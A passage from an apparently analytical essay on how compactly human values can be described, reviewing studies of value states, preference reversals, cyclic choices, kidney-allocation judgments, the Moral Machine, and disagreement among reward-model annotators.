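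Both findings can be true of the same people. Suppose the within-person variance is three times the between-person variance. Two single reports then correlate at 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. A weekly average of 35 independent reports has only a thirty-fifth of the within-person variance, so two weekly averages correlate at 1/(1 + 3/35), or about 0.92.

These figures also affect the choice of tolerance. If the tolerated error equals the within-person variance, as suggested earlier, describing this person takes no bits, because people differ from each other by less than the error allowed. If the tolerated error is the variance left in a weekly average, each trait takes about 1.8 bits. The first tolerance suits predicting a person's next hour. The second is better for acting on that person's behalf for years, since errors about lasting priorities add up while passing moods mostly cancel out.

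The spread of a person's behaviour was also stable, so some people are reliably more changeable than others. For extraversion, the spread partly reflected how strongly a person reacted to cues such as the time of day and the number of people present. If values work the same way, a description might need two numbers for each value, an average and a sensitivity to circumstances. In the worked count, one person's 19 weights would then take 152 bits instead of 76.

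Estimates of how much each person varies differ between studies. According to *How Stable, Really?*, later work by Fleeson and Gallagher again found more variation within people than between them. But in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (2026), the intraclass correlations for momentary behaviour ranged from 0.48 for extraversion to 0.58 for agreeableness, meaning that about half the variation was between people and half within them.

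Some of the variation might come from how people use rating scales, since a person who likes extreme answers will look changeable on any question. *Assessing Validity and Bias of Within-Person Variability in Affect and Personality* tested this with 399 people over seven days. If rating style were the main cause, people whose ratings of their moods and behaviour varied a lot should also have varied in their ratings of something unrelated. Only one of the ten correlations between the two kinds of variability was statistically significant. Rating style is therefore unlikely to explain most of the variation, though one week may not represent a person's usual variability.

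### Value traits and value states

Ewa Skimina, Schwartz and three co-authors applied this approach to values. They distinguish a *value trait*, which is what a person considers important in general, from a *value state*, which is what matters to that person during a particular act. Someone may care deeply about helping friends but not think of it while brushing their teeth.

Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, studied 374 people in Poland, mostly young women. Seven times a day for a week, the researchers prompted them to report what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes and whether they had chosen to do it. Participants then rated from 1 to 4 how important each of nine aims had been during the activity. The aim was to enjoy yourself for hedonism, to avoid danger for security, and to help people you care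 about for benevolence. The researchers left out tradition because they assumed people seldom pursue it in everyday acts.

Participants reported 13,873 acts, about 37 each. They described 9,592 as their own choice and 4,254 as imposed by other people or by circumstances, and left 27 unclassified. The value states formed Schwartz's circle during chosen acts but not during imposed ones.

The researchers had predicted this difference. In Schwartz's theory, the circle comes from conflicts that people face when they act. Someone with a free evening has to choose between enjoying it and doing what a relative expects. If a manager has already decided how an employee will spend the evening, the employee's ratings need not reflect this trade-off. There were fewer imposed acts than chosen ones, but there were still more than 4,000, which should be enough to reveal a strong pattern. The result suggests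 that a record of everything a person does would be a poor guide to their values unless it also showed which acts they were free to refuse.

*Personality traits and value preferences at different levels of their hierarchical structure* (Skimina, 2020) reports that the value states varied more within people than between them, so their intraclass correlations were below 0.5. The order of importance also differed substantially between states and traits, and Skimina and colleagues suggest that value states depend more on the situation than on a person's general ranking. But the two rankings measure different things. A father may put his family's welfare first and still spend most of the day on tasks that don't affect it. Helping people he cares about would then rank low among his value states even if his priorities never changed.

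The activities associated with each value fit this explanation. Skimina reports that people cared most about avoiding danger when they were travelling in a vehicle, about being better than others when they were learning, and about enjoyment during leisure. Nearly everyone has a reason to think about danger in a car, however much they value safety in general.

People's general ratings of their values are a weak guide to what they do. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) compared 703 people's ratings of 19 values with how often they reported doing each of 209 everyday things in the past year. The strongest correlations included those between tradition and following religious programmes on radio or television (0.37) and between independence of thought and buying books (0.32), but most were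 much weaker. When the researchers combined the ten acts most closely related to each value, the average correlation was only 0.32, which means the ratings accounted for about a tenth of the variation in reported behaviour. That figure is probably too high, because they chose the ten acts after seeing the correlations. However, the list had few acts from work or from dealings with other people, where achievement and benevolence are most likely to matter.

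One act can also serve opposite values for different people. One person may go to a party for the excitement and another because friends expect it. So knowing what someone did, even by choice, doesn't settle which value motivated them.

### Patterns across people and patterns within one person

Researchers often assume that a pattern found across people also holds within each person. This assumption is safe if the process is *ergodic*, roughly meaning that following one person for a long time gives the same statistics as measuring many people once. Ergodicity requires that everyone follow the same pattern and that the pattern not change over time. Fleeson's participants fail the first condition because they varied around different averages.

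Suppose Ann and Ben rate the importance of achievement and kindness on three days. Ann gives achievement 2, 3 and 4, and kindness 4, 3 and 2. Ben gives achievement 5, 6 and 7, and kindness 7, 6 and 5. For both, kindness falls by one point whenever achievement rises by one, a correlation of −1. But Ben rates everything higher than Ann, so the correlation across all six pairs of ratings is 0.54. Anyone who looked only at the pooled ratings would conclude that the two values support each other.

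Subtracting each person's average from their ratings solves the problem here, because Ann and Ben follow the same pattern around different averages. It doesn't help if the patterns differ. Carla, for example, may be a nurse who feels most successful on days she helps most, so her two ratings rise and fall together. *Towards a unified framework* (Voelkle, 2014) uses the term *conditional equivalence* for studying partial matches between the structure across people and the structure within them when the two differ overall.

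In the study of 703 people, those who prayed often tended to value tradition (a correlation of 0.34), but how much people valued caring for friends and family had almost no relation to how often they prayed (0.01). But Skimina reports that this kind of care matters more to a person during religious practices than at other times, perhaps because people pray for those they love. A researcher who only compared people who pray with people who don't would miss this link.

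*Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states* (Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle, 2021) separately examined four structures, those of traits and states between people and those of traits and states within them. In three rounds, five to seven weeks apart, samples of 449, 293 and 218 adults filled in a values questionnaire and reported their value states for a week. Some people were in more than one sample. All four structures were stable over time and agreed to some degree with Schwartz's circle, though each also deviated from it. The researchers argue that the structure of states within people tests the theory most accurately, because conflicts between values occur within people.

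This affects description length because describing a person's values might take more than a list of weights. Nineteen values have 171 correlations between them, which take 1,710 bits at 10 bits each. If the same values rise and fall together in everyone, the shared part of the description can include those correlations once. If each person has a separate pattern, one person's description grows from 76 bits to nearly 1,800.

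The circle appears within people, which supports the shared pattern, but only as an average. Researchers compute it from everyone's reports combined, so it may still be wrong about Carla. One week of her reports is too little to tell, because nine value states have 36 correlations and a typical participant sends only about 37 reports. With so few reports, a true correlation of zero will often come out anywhere between −0.3 and 0.3.

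### Stability over years

Momentary variation is weak evidence of whether a person's priorities last. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* followed Dutch adults from 2008 to 2020 and measured how consistently they ranked relative to each other on nine values. The correlation between consecutive rounds averaged about 0.53, with power among the least stable values and stimulation and security among the most stable. Over the full 12 years, it averaged 0.44.

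The average correlation between rounds was almost the same over three years (0.525, from 2017 to 2020) as over one (0.532, from 2008 to 2009). If lasting change were the main reason for the low correlations, three years should have lowered them clearly more than one. Most of the gap between 0.53 and a perfect correlation is therefore probably measurement error or change that soon reverses. If 0.532 is about the highest correlation this questionnaire can produce, the 12-year figure of 0.441 is 83% of that maximum, which suggests that people's underlying positions are quite stable. By the same reasoning, much of the within-person variance in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* probably isn't real development.

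German data show similar stability, though it varied by value. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* surveyed fewer than 200 people about every three and a half years, starting in 1999, when their average age was 28. The correlation for openness to change rose from 0.55 between the first two rounds to 0.67 between the last two, while the correlation for conservation started at 0.69 and then fell.

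None of these correlations is as high as the 0.9 for weekly averages of behaviour, but the comparison understates the stability of values, because Fleeson averaged many reports from each week while the panels used one questionnaire per round. Both sets of studies are consistent with priorities that last for years, with a good deal of variation around them.

### Fixed weights or changing weights

That variation may arise because situations change while a person's weights stay the same. If so, the questionnaire's one weight per value is enough to describe their values. Or the weights themselves may depend on the situation, and then the description has to be longer than a questionnaire suggests.

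A simple model of the first explanation is

importance at the moment = the person's weight × what is at stake.

Suppose Ann's weight on safety is 2 and Ben's is 1:

| | Driving on ice | Cooking | Watching television |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is at stake for safety | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Ann's rating | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben's rating | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Most of the variation in these ratings is within Ann and within Ben, yet one number is enough to describe each of them. The program must also include the fact that ice is dangerous and television isn't, but that fact is the same for everyone, so it belongs to the shared part. The gap between Ann and Ben goes from three points on the ice to none in front of the television, and this also follows from their two fixed weights.

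Suppose Ben rates safety at 1 on the ice and 3 in the kitchen. If the stakes are the same in both places, no single weight produces both answers. Ben may care more about safety in the kitchen than on the ice, in which case describing his values takes a weight for each place. Or he may think his kitchen is more dangerous than the ice, in which case he and Ann differ in their beliefs and one weight is still enough for him.

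Much of the evidence fits the model with fixed weights. People's perceptions of their situations change even more than their behaviour does, with intraclass correlations of only 0.11 to 0.25 in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*. If what is at stake changes this much, value states will vary a lot even when weights don't. One weight per person also easily explains the link between travelling and avoiding danger.

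Other results are harder to reconcile with fixed weights. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, a review of experiments, describes how a cue can make people temporarily rate a value as more important, even when the question is about their priorities in general. If the weights were fixed, that general rating shouldn't change. But the cue may only bring the value to mind, without changing what the person would give up for it. Fleeson also found that people differ in how strongly they react to company, so one number per trait isn't quite enough, though a second number would cover this difference.

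People's values may influence the situations they get into, which complicates both explanations. A person who seeks power may often compete with others, and a high average for achievement would then partly reflect their circumstances. Kesberg and Keller (2018), in *The Relation Between Human Values and Perceived Situation Characteristics in Everyday Life*, asked 238 Americans and Germans to reconstruct a day. Those who valued power reported more situations involving deception, and those who valued benevolence reported fewer, but the overall results showed no clear pattern.

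The intraclass correlation can't distinguish fixed weights from changing ones, because it combines all the variation within a person into one quantity. For example, 20% of the variation in safety ratings might come from lasting differences between people, 40% from situations that affect everyone alike, 30% from noise, and 10% from personal reactions that recur whenever the same situation does. The intraclass correlation would then be about 0.2, which makes people look highly inconsistent. But only the 10% from recurring personal reactions could make a person's description longer than the questionnaire's, and part of that might follow from fixed weights, as the gap between Ann and Ben did.

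To isolate that part, researchers would need to put the same people into the same situations more than once. They would also need to ask what each person thinks is at stake and how much of one value they would give up for more of another, since an answer like "very important" doesn't show how they would make that trade-off. Repeated choices between fixed options meet some of these requirements. If Ben's unusual concern for safety in the kitchen came back each time, and his beliefs about the danger didn't explain it, then the weight he gives safety would depend on the situation.

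A rougher test may be possible with existing data. The 2021 study collected up to three separate weeks of reports, and Skimina and colleagues had earlier sorted everyday acts into 88 categories. Researchers could check whether someone who cared unusually little about enjoyment while cooking in the first week also did in the third. With about 37 reports a week, this would work only for common activities such as eating, working and travelling, and it still wouldn't control for differences in beliefs. But if one weight and one sensitivity per value predicted the later reports as well as separate weights for each activity did, there would be little reason to use separate weights to describe everyday life.

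## Choice experiments on consistency and disagreement

The worked counts rest on the assumption that each person has a definite set of weights, and therefore an ordering of outcomes that a program could print. Psychologists have tested this assumption by having people choose between the same options many times, or compare them in more than one way. Many of these experiments use gambles for small sums, which are easy to vary precisely. People don't generally value such gambles for their own sake, but someone who doesn't rank them consistently may not rank freedom and security consistently either.

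### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, compared bets such as these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

On average the two bets pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet they would rather play in each of 12 such pairs. About an hour later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In the six pairs for which Lichtenstein and Slovic give figures, the students chose the safer bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the riskier one. When they chose the riskier bet, they put a higher price on the safer one only 6% of the time.

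Random mistakes don't explain these reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried a model in which both answers reflect the same true preferences but people sometimes misreport them, and no error rates made it fit the data. In another experiment, 14 students played for real money after long instructions and two chances to reconsider. They still reversed their preference in 56% of the cases where they chose the safer bet. The experimenter then pointed out the inconsistency to 11 of them. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after seeing how someone could keep taking their points by selling them one bet, swapping it for the other and buying that one back. The other two never changed their answers.

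When people price a bet, they seem to start from the amount they could win and then lower it too little to account for the poor odds. They have no such starting point when they choose between two bets.

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes how the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit preference reversals. They controlled for 13 possible flaws, including the possibility that people behave oddly around psychologists, and the reversals remained. *The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) attributes most reversals to how people were asked, and especially to their overpricing the riskier bet. Only 10% of the reversals involved a cycle in people's choices. So one person may have a consistent ordering when choosing and a different one when naming prices.

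Two orderings take more bits to describe than one, but most of the extra bits are shared across people. Nearly everyone who reverses their preference does so in the same direction, so a program can state the bias once for all of them.

It is harder to decide which ordering describes what the person values. Slovic reports an experiment in which 41% of participants chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher money value on the computer. In another, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and only 4% of their answers implied the same choice. An AI that learned the value of a life from the choices would act differently from one that learned it from the filled-in figures, even if the two descriptions of people's values were equally long.

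### Choices that form a cycle

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) looked for cycles within a single person's choices. The experiment used five gambles, *a* to *e*. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in equal steps, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Each card showed the chance only as a shaded part of a disc, so a single step was hard to see. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chance between neighboring gambles and take the larger prize, but to notice the difference between *a* and *e* and take the better chance.

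Eighteen Harvard students took a preliminary test, and the eight who showed this pattern returned for five weekly sessions, over which they chose between each pair of gambles 20 times. One student chose *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80% and *d* over *e* 85%, yet chose *e* over *a* 85% of the time. Six of the eight had cycles of this kind. When Tversky explained the idea of consistent preferences, the students were almost certain that theirs were consistent.

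One person's preferences can form a cycle, as the townspeople's majority votes did, and in both cases the cycle can make the preferences longer to describe. But these students' choices seem to follow a short rule, which is to take the larger prize unless the chances of winning differ by more than a certain amount, and in that case to take the better chance. The rule and one number, the threshold, determine the choice between any two gambles. A person's preferences can therefore be inconsistent and still easy to describe, although nobody can maximise them, because some sets of options have no best member.

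### Rankings that vary from moment to moment

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that most such data are not evidence of cycles. Counting which option a person usually chooses amounts to holding a vote among the person's preferences at different times, so it can produce a cycle even if the person never holds cyclic preferences at any one time. Suppose Ann keeps her own ranking of freedom, security and equality on Mondays, but has Ben's on Tuesdays and Carla's on Wednesdays. Her preferences contain no cycle on any day, but over the three days she prefers freedom to security twice, security to equality twice, and equality to freedom twice.

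In their model, each choice comes from some complete ranking, but the ranking may be different the next time. This still limits what a person can do. For any three options,

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1,

where P is how often the person chooses the first option over the second. Ann's figures give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1, so she just meets the limit. Someone who chose x over y and y over z 90% of the time would have to choose x over z at least 80% of the time.

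Six of Tversky's eight students broke the limit, but according to Regenwetter and colleagues, only one broke it by clearly more than chance would explain. They also ran a new experiment with 18 students whom they hadn't selected for inconsistency. Each student chose 20 times between each pair of gambles in three sets of five. Of the 54 sets of choices, one per student for each set of gambles, two broke the limit significantly, and both came from the same student.

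A good fit means less if the test rarely rejects anyone. Regenwetter and colleagues simulated 1,000 randomly chosen patterns outside the limit, and their test rejected 77% of them. Random patterns, however, may be easier to detect than the particular cycles Tversky predicted. The test also assumes that choices are independent. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, notes that this means assuming a person draws a ranking at random for each choice, which would be wrong for someone who keeps one ranking for a whole session.

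In *Violations of transitive preference* (2024), Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues instead compared the varying-rankings model with specific rules that can produce cycles, using data from 116 people in Tversky's experiment and four replications. For three of Tversky's eight students, the best-supported rule broke the limit above, so varying rankings explain their choices poorly. For three others, the best-supported rule produced cycles in their usual choices but stayed within the limit, so varying rankings could still explain their choices. Earlier analyses of the same five experiments had found strong evidence against varying rankings for about a quarter of participants. The share may be lower among people in general, because Tversky picked students who seemed likely to produce cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues' reply probably holds for most people, but a minority seem to have real cycles.

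A person whose preferences are consistent at every moment can still take many numbers to describe, because their ranking may change over time. Five gambles have 120 possible rankings, so fully recording how often a person holds each one takes 119 numbers. One of the rules that Ranyard and colleagues tested, which weighs the difference in chances against the difference in prizes, takes only two numbers per person, even though it can produce cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

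The reason a ranking changes matters. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a professor who always meets a student at the place nearest to that day's classroom. The professor's choices among three places appear to form a cycle, but "the nearest place" describes the preference completely. The choices vary because of the teaching timetable, which isn't part of what the professor values.

### Preferences that people construct when asked

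Slovic draws the more radical conclusion from preference reversals that people often have no stored preference to report. They construct an answer on the spot, using whatever the question brings to their attention, instead of reading it off a "master list". Slovic applies this to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, surgical treatments and environmental policies. For example, someone who has never weighed clean air against a faster computer has no stored judgment of how much of one they would give up for the other.

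If that's right, a description of the person has to specify how they get from a question to an answer, because many of the preferences that a compressed list would encode don't exist. This method may be far shorter than the answers it produces, just as the rules of long multiplication are shorter than a table of products. If people also share the method, only the concerns that each person brings to it need to be described individually. But if answers depend on wording, mood and recent memories in ways peculiar to each person, describing the method could take more bits than any list of preferences. The experiments have mostly found shared regularities, but they are designed to detect effects that show up across many participants and would miss most personal ones.

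A constructed preference also suggests a wider tolerance. Suppose the amount Ann would accept for dirtier air ranges from $200 to $800 a year, depending on how somebody asks. An exact figure of $500 is more precise than her values are. Specifying an amount with a wider tolerance takes fewer bits, so values with such gaps are somewhat shorter to describe. They also leave some decisions open, and whoever builds an AI to act for Ann has to settle those some other way.

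Economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Practice may have revealed a single ordering that participants already had, or they may have learned a new one from the penalties. An experiment could help separate these explanations by starting people's training with different questions and checking whether those with similar initial choices end up with similar orderings.

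### Who should get the kidney

Moral choices are closer to what people value for its own sake. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make them harder to recognise. The first study described patients by years of life they would gain, child dependents, past drinking and serious crimes. The second used years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, future working hours and obesity. The analysis excludes people who answered fewer than 300 questions, which leaves 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

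The researchers designed three of the repeated pairs to be easy and three to be controversial. On the easy pairs, over 99% of answers favoured the same patient. On the controversial pairs in the second study, participants departed from their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time. In the first study, only one pair proved controversial, and participants departed from their usual choice on it 10% of the time. Only five of the 52 people in the second study never changed an answer on any repeated pair. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had found a similar range in sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether to kill some people to save others, with 8% to 20% of participants switching sides.

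Haste doesn't seem to explain the changed answers. On each controversial pair, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used the weights to score the patients. The closer the two patients' scores, the more often that person's answer changed (the gap in scores had a correlation of 0.54 with stability). Part of this correlation is automatic, because the weights came partly from the same answers. Still, the result is consistent with people having fairly steady weights and wavering when two patients score nearly the same. A program could describe such a person with five weights and a noise level, without a list of exceptions.

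A set of weights may still be the wrong kind of description. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the public about how kidneys should be allocated. They warn that the wrong type of model can make an AI's moral decisions less accurate and less reliable. Someone might always favour the patient with more dependents and consider life expectancy only to break ties. A weighted sum can reproduce this rule by giving dependents a very large weight. But it can't reproduce the rule of someone who cares about past drinking only if it caused the kidney disease, unless the model also includes the cause. That rule is simple to state, but the person's answers would look like noise in a survey that left out the cause.

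### Shared and regional judgments in the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, an MIT website, asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't avoid killing someone. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues reported about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Overall, visitors strongly preferred to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied by region. When Awad and colleagues sorted countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters, the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, than in the Southern one, which includes much of Latin America.

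Much as in value questionnaires, the preferences share a common direction but differ in weight. But the website's visitors chose to take part and aren't a representative sample of their countries, and the site wasn't designed to repeat a question to the same person days later. Its data are therefore good evidence about averages but poor evidence about how much of the disagreement lasts.

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), by Kim and colleagues, used Moral Machine data to test a *hierarchical* model, which estimates a group's weights and each member's weights together. In the simplest model of this kind, the estimate for one person is

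group average + k × (person's own average − group average),

where k = n × between-person variance / (n × between-person variance + within-person variance), and n is the number of answers from that person. Suppose the between-person variance is 1, the within-person variance is 4, and the group gives sparing the young an average weight of 5. If one answer from Ben points to a weight of 9, k is 0.2 and the model estimates 5.8. If 13 answers average 9, k is 0.76 and the estimate rises to about 8.1.

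This works much like a description with a shared part and an individual remainder. The model stores the group's weights once and adjusts them for each person only as far as the evidence justifies. With few answers per person, its estimates will therefore make people look more alike than they are, so they can't alone show that individual remainders are small.

### Agreement with oneself and with others

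Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and checked how often two models' choices of patient matched, across all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, the choices matched on 80% of pairs for models of the same person and 73% for models of different people. The researchers were surprised that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with others.

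However, the comparison probably understates the difference. Each same-person model learned from one session of at most 60 choices, while the models used to compare different people learned from all of a person's sessions. When the researchers simulated someone who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models from different sessions still agreed on only 89% of pairs. Limited data therefore lowered the same-person figure even when the person's rule stayed the same.

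The repeated pairs allow a more direct comparison. If someone picks one patient 86% of the time, two of that person's answers will match 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). The average match rate is higher because some participants were much steadier than others. The published figures imply that two answers from the same person matched about 79% to 82% of the time on the three controversial pairs in the second study. Two answers drawn at random from the whole group matched 50% to 60% of the time.

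For a choice between two options, the intraclass correlation is

(same-person agreement − different-person agreement) / (1 − different-person agreement).

For the controversial pairs this gives 0.54 to 0.59, so slightly more than half of the variation came from differences between people that lasted through the two weeks. On one of these pairs the group split 53% to 47%, so a vote could easily have gone the other way in another session. Most individuals leaned clearly to one side, though, so one person's answer can be more definite than the group's.

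Tversky's published choice frequencies allow the same calculation for gambles. Two choices by the same student matched hardly more often than choices by two different students, partly because the gambles were almost equally good and partly because Tversky had selected students who behaved alike.

| Study | What the figures compare | Same person | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky, gambles | Answers from 8 selected students on 10 pairs | 59% | 55% |
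| Boerstler and colleagues, second study | Answers on 3 easy pairs | 98–99% | 98–99% |
| Boerstler and colleagues, second study | Answers on 3 controversial pairs | 79–82% | 50–60% |
| Boerstler and colleagues, first study | Fitted models, all possible pairs | 81% | 75% |
| Boerstler and colleagues, second study | Fitted models, all possible pairs | 80% | 73% |

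## Disagreement among the people who train reward models

AI developers collect people's choices on a much larger scale than psychologists do. They train reward models on thousands of labels, each recording which of two responses to a user's request an annotator preferred, and then train language models to produce responses that the reward models score highly. Annotators often disagree, but developers rarely ask the same annotator the same question twice, so it's usually impossible to tell from the data how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences in people's values and how much from passing changes within one person.

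### How many labels become one score

In the usual theory, as Dong and colleagues describe it, each annotator places a definite value on every response. In each comparison, random errors shift both values, and the annotator picks the response that comes out higher. If the errors follow a certain distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula given earlier. An annotator who values response A one unit above B then picks A 73% of the time, or 88% if the gap is two units.

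In this theory annotators may have different values, but the reward model learns only one score for each response from their pooled labels. Suppose 73% of the labels favour A over B. The two scores will differ by one unit if every annotator prefers A and slips 27% of the time. They will also differ by one unit if 73% of annotators always pick A and the rest always pick B. A group with no real disagreement and a group with a permanent minority can therefore produce the same reward model. (With more than two responses, the pooled scores rank them by Borda count, as explained earlier.)

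The habit of treating disagreement as error is older than language models. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) mentions Dawid and Skene's 1979 method for inferring a single correct label from several unreliable annotators. This makes sense when a question has a correct answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Standard reward modelling applies the same assumption to preferences, and developers often keep only the majority's label for each pair of responses. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) objected to this practice in language research generally, because two different labels may both be plausible.

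### Agreement rates since the first reward models

In an early project by Ziegler and colleagues, annotators picked the best of four responses, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the project's researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with their paid annotators only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task.

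Later teams trained their annotators more closely. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators who compared two summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time, and researchers 73% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 72.6% agreement among the annotators whose labels trained the model, and slightly more, 77.3%, among a separate group who hadn't taken the screening test. Anthropic didn't select its annotators for agreement, and they agreed with the company's researchers about 63% of the time, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The people who checked 300 pairs for *TaP* (2025) agreed nearly 80% of the time.

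Researchers on the summary project agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the easiest. Agreement reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed with each other. Some of them may have deferred to a colleague. But if a conversation can remove most of a disagreement, it probably arose because one person had overlooked something or read it differently, rather than because their values conflicted.

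### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

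The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a pair can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
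| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Unclear requests and matters of style account for most of the disagreement. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and received answers of 356 and 53 words. An annotator who picks the short answer may be in a hurry, and may have the same values as one who picks the long answer. Another user told the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described itself as a server and the other printed a command prompt, and both are sensible readings of the request.

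Some of the other categories are closer to values. People may care about beauty for its own sake, and annotators who disagree about whether a model should explain how to physically discipline a pet may have different views on cruelty. But disagreements over safety and ways of refusing were common only in MultiPref, which includes requests from a collection designed to test harmlessness. So the share of disagreement that concerns values depends a lot on which requests a dataset's developers chose.

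Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than error. Their categories show that disagreement usually has an understandable cause, but not that individual tastes are stable. No annotator labelled the same pair twice, so the data can't show whether someone who prefers the short answer on Monday would still prefer it on Friday.

The standard reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored diverging pairs about as decisively as pairs on which annotators agreed, even when the training data included every individual label. They also trained models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single one. On a measure of how well a model identifies diverging pairs, where 0.5 is chance, these models scored between 0.58 and 0.65, while the standard ones scored between 0.40 and 0.49. A response's text can therefore help predict whether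 people will disagree about it, but not whether the same people would disagree again.

### The same annotator on another day

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no analysis of one-off labels can show why annotators disagree. If annotators split evenly between A and B, half may firmly prefer A and half B, they may all waver between the two, or none may have a preference and they pick at random because the form requires an answer. All three groups produce the same labels, however many annotators take part. Repeating questions to the same people shows how much of the disagreement lasts, and letting people decline to choose shows how often they have no preference.

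Few preference datasets include such repeats, but the one from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) does. The paper studied whether people like a chatbot's answers better when it uses what it remembers about them. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Same response preferred three days later | Rate |
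|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These people gave the same answer both times in about two-thirds of comparisons, but the sample is very small. If the 75 comparisons were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%. They came from only ten people, so the uncertainty is greater than that. The gap between strong and slight preferences makes sense but could also be chance. Participants could answer "about the same", so some of the 24 changed answers may have moved to or from a tie rather than reversed.

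In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) measured how much annotators agreed with each other and with their own earlier labels on the same material. They asked 25 annotators, including psychologists, teachers, parents and teenagers, to identify which of 20 persuasion techniques appeared in written dialogues. Each annotator labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, and then the first 30 again from scratch, about three weeks after the first time. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

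| Annotators | Agreement with each other, first round | Agreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 0.319 | 0.442 |
| Experts | 0.383 | 0.514 |
| Non-experts | 0.290 | 0.394 |

Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If chance disagreement was about the same in both columns, a person's two sets of labels differed from each other 82% as much as two different people's labels did (0.558/0.681). Most of the apparent disagreement between annotators would then have appeared even if one person had labeled the same items twice.

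Some annotators changed their answers because they had learned something, so not all of this variation is error. The annotators became faster and more confident, and they often replaced a vague label, such as "liking", with a more specific one. A language model also did slightly better when trained on the second round of labels. The task has little to do with values, since people can agree that a speaker is using flattery but disagree about whether that is wrong.

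People are far more consistent on some tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and when they saw a pair again in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. The 68% and the 0.442 describe particular tasks and are not general rates of human inconsistency.

### How much agreement to expect from people with the same values

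Suppose an annotator has a definite preference on every pair but picks the wrong response with probability e, independently each time. Two of this person's labels for the same pair match if both are right or both are wrong, so

self-agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e).

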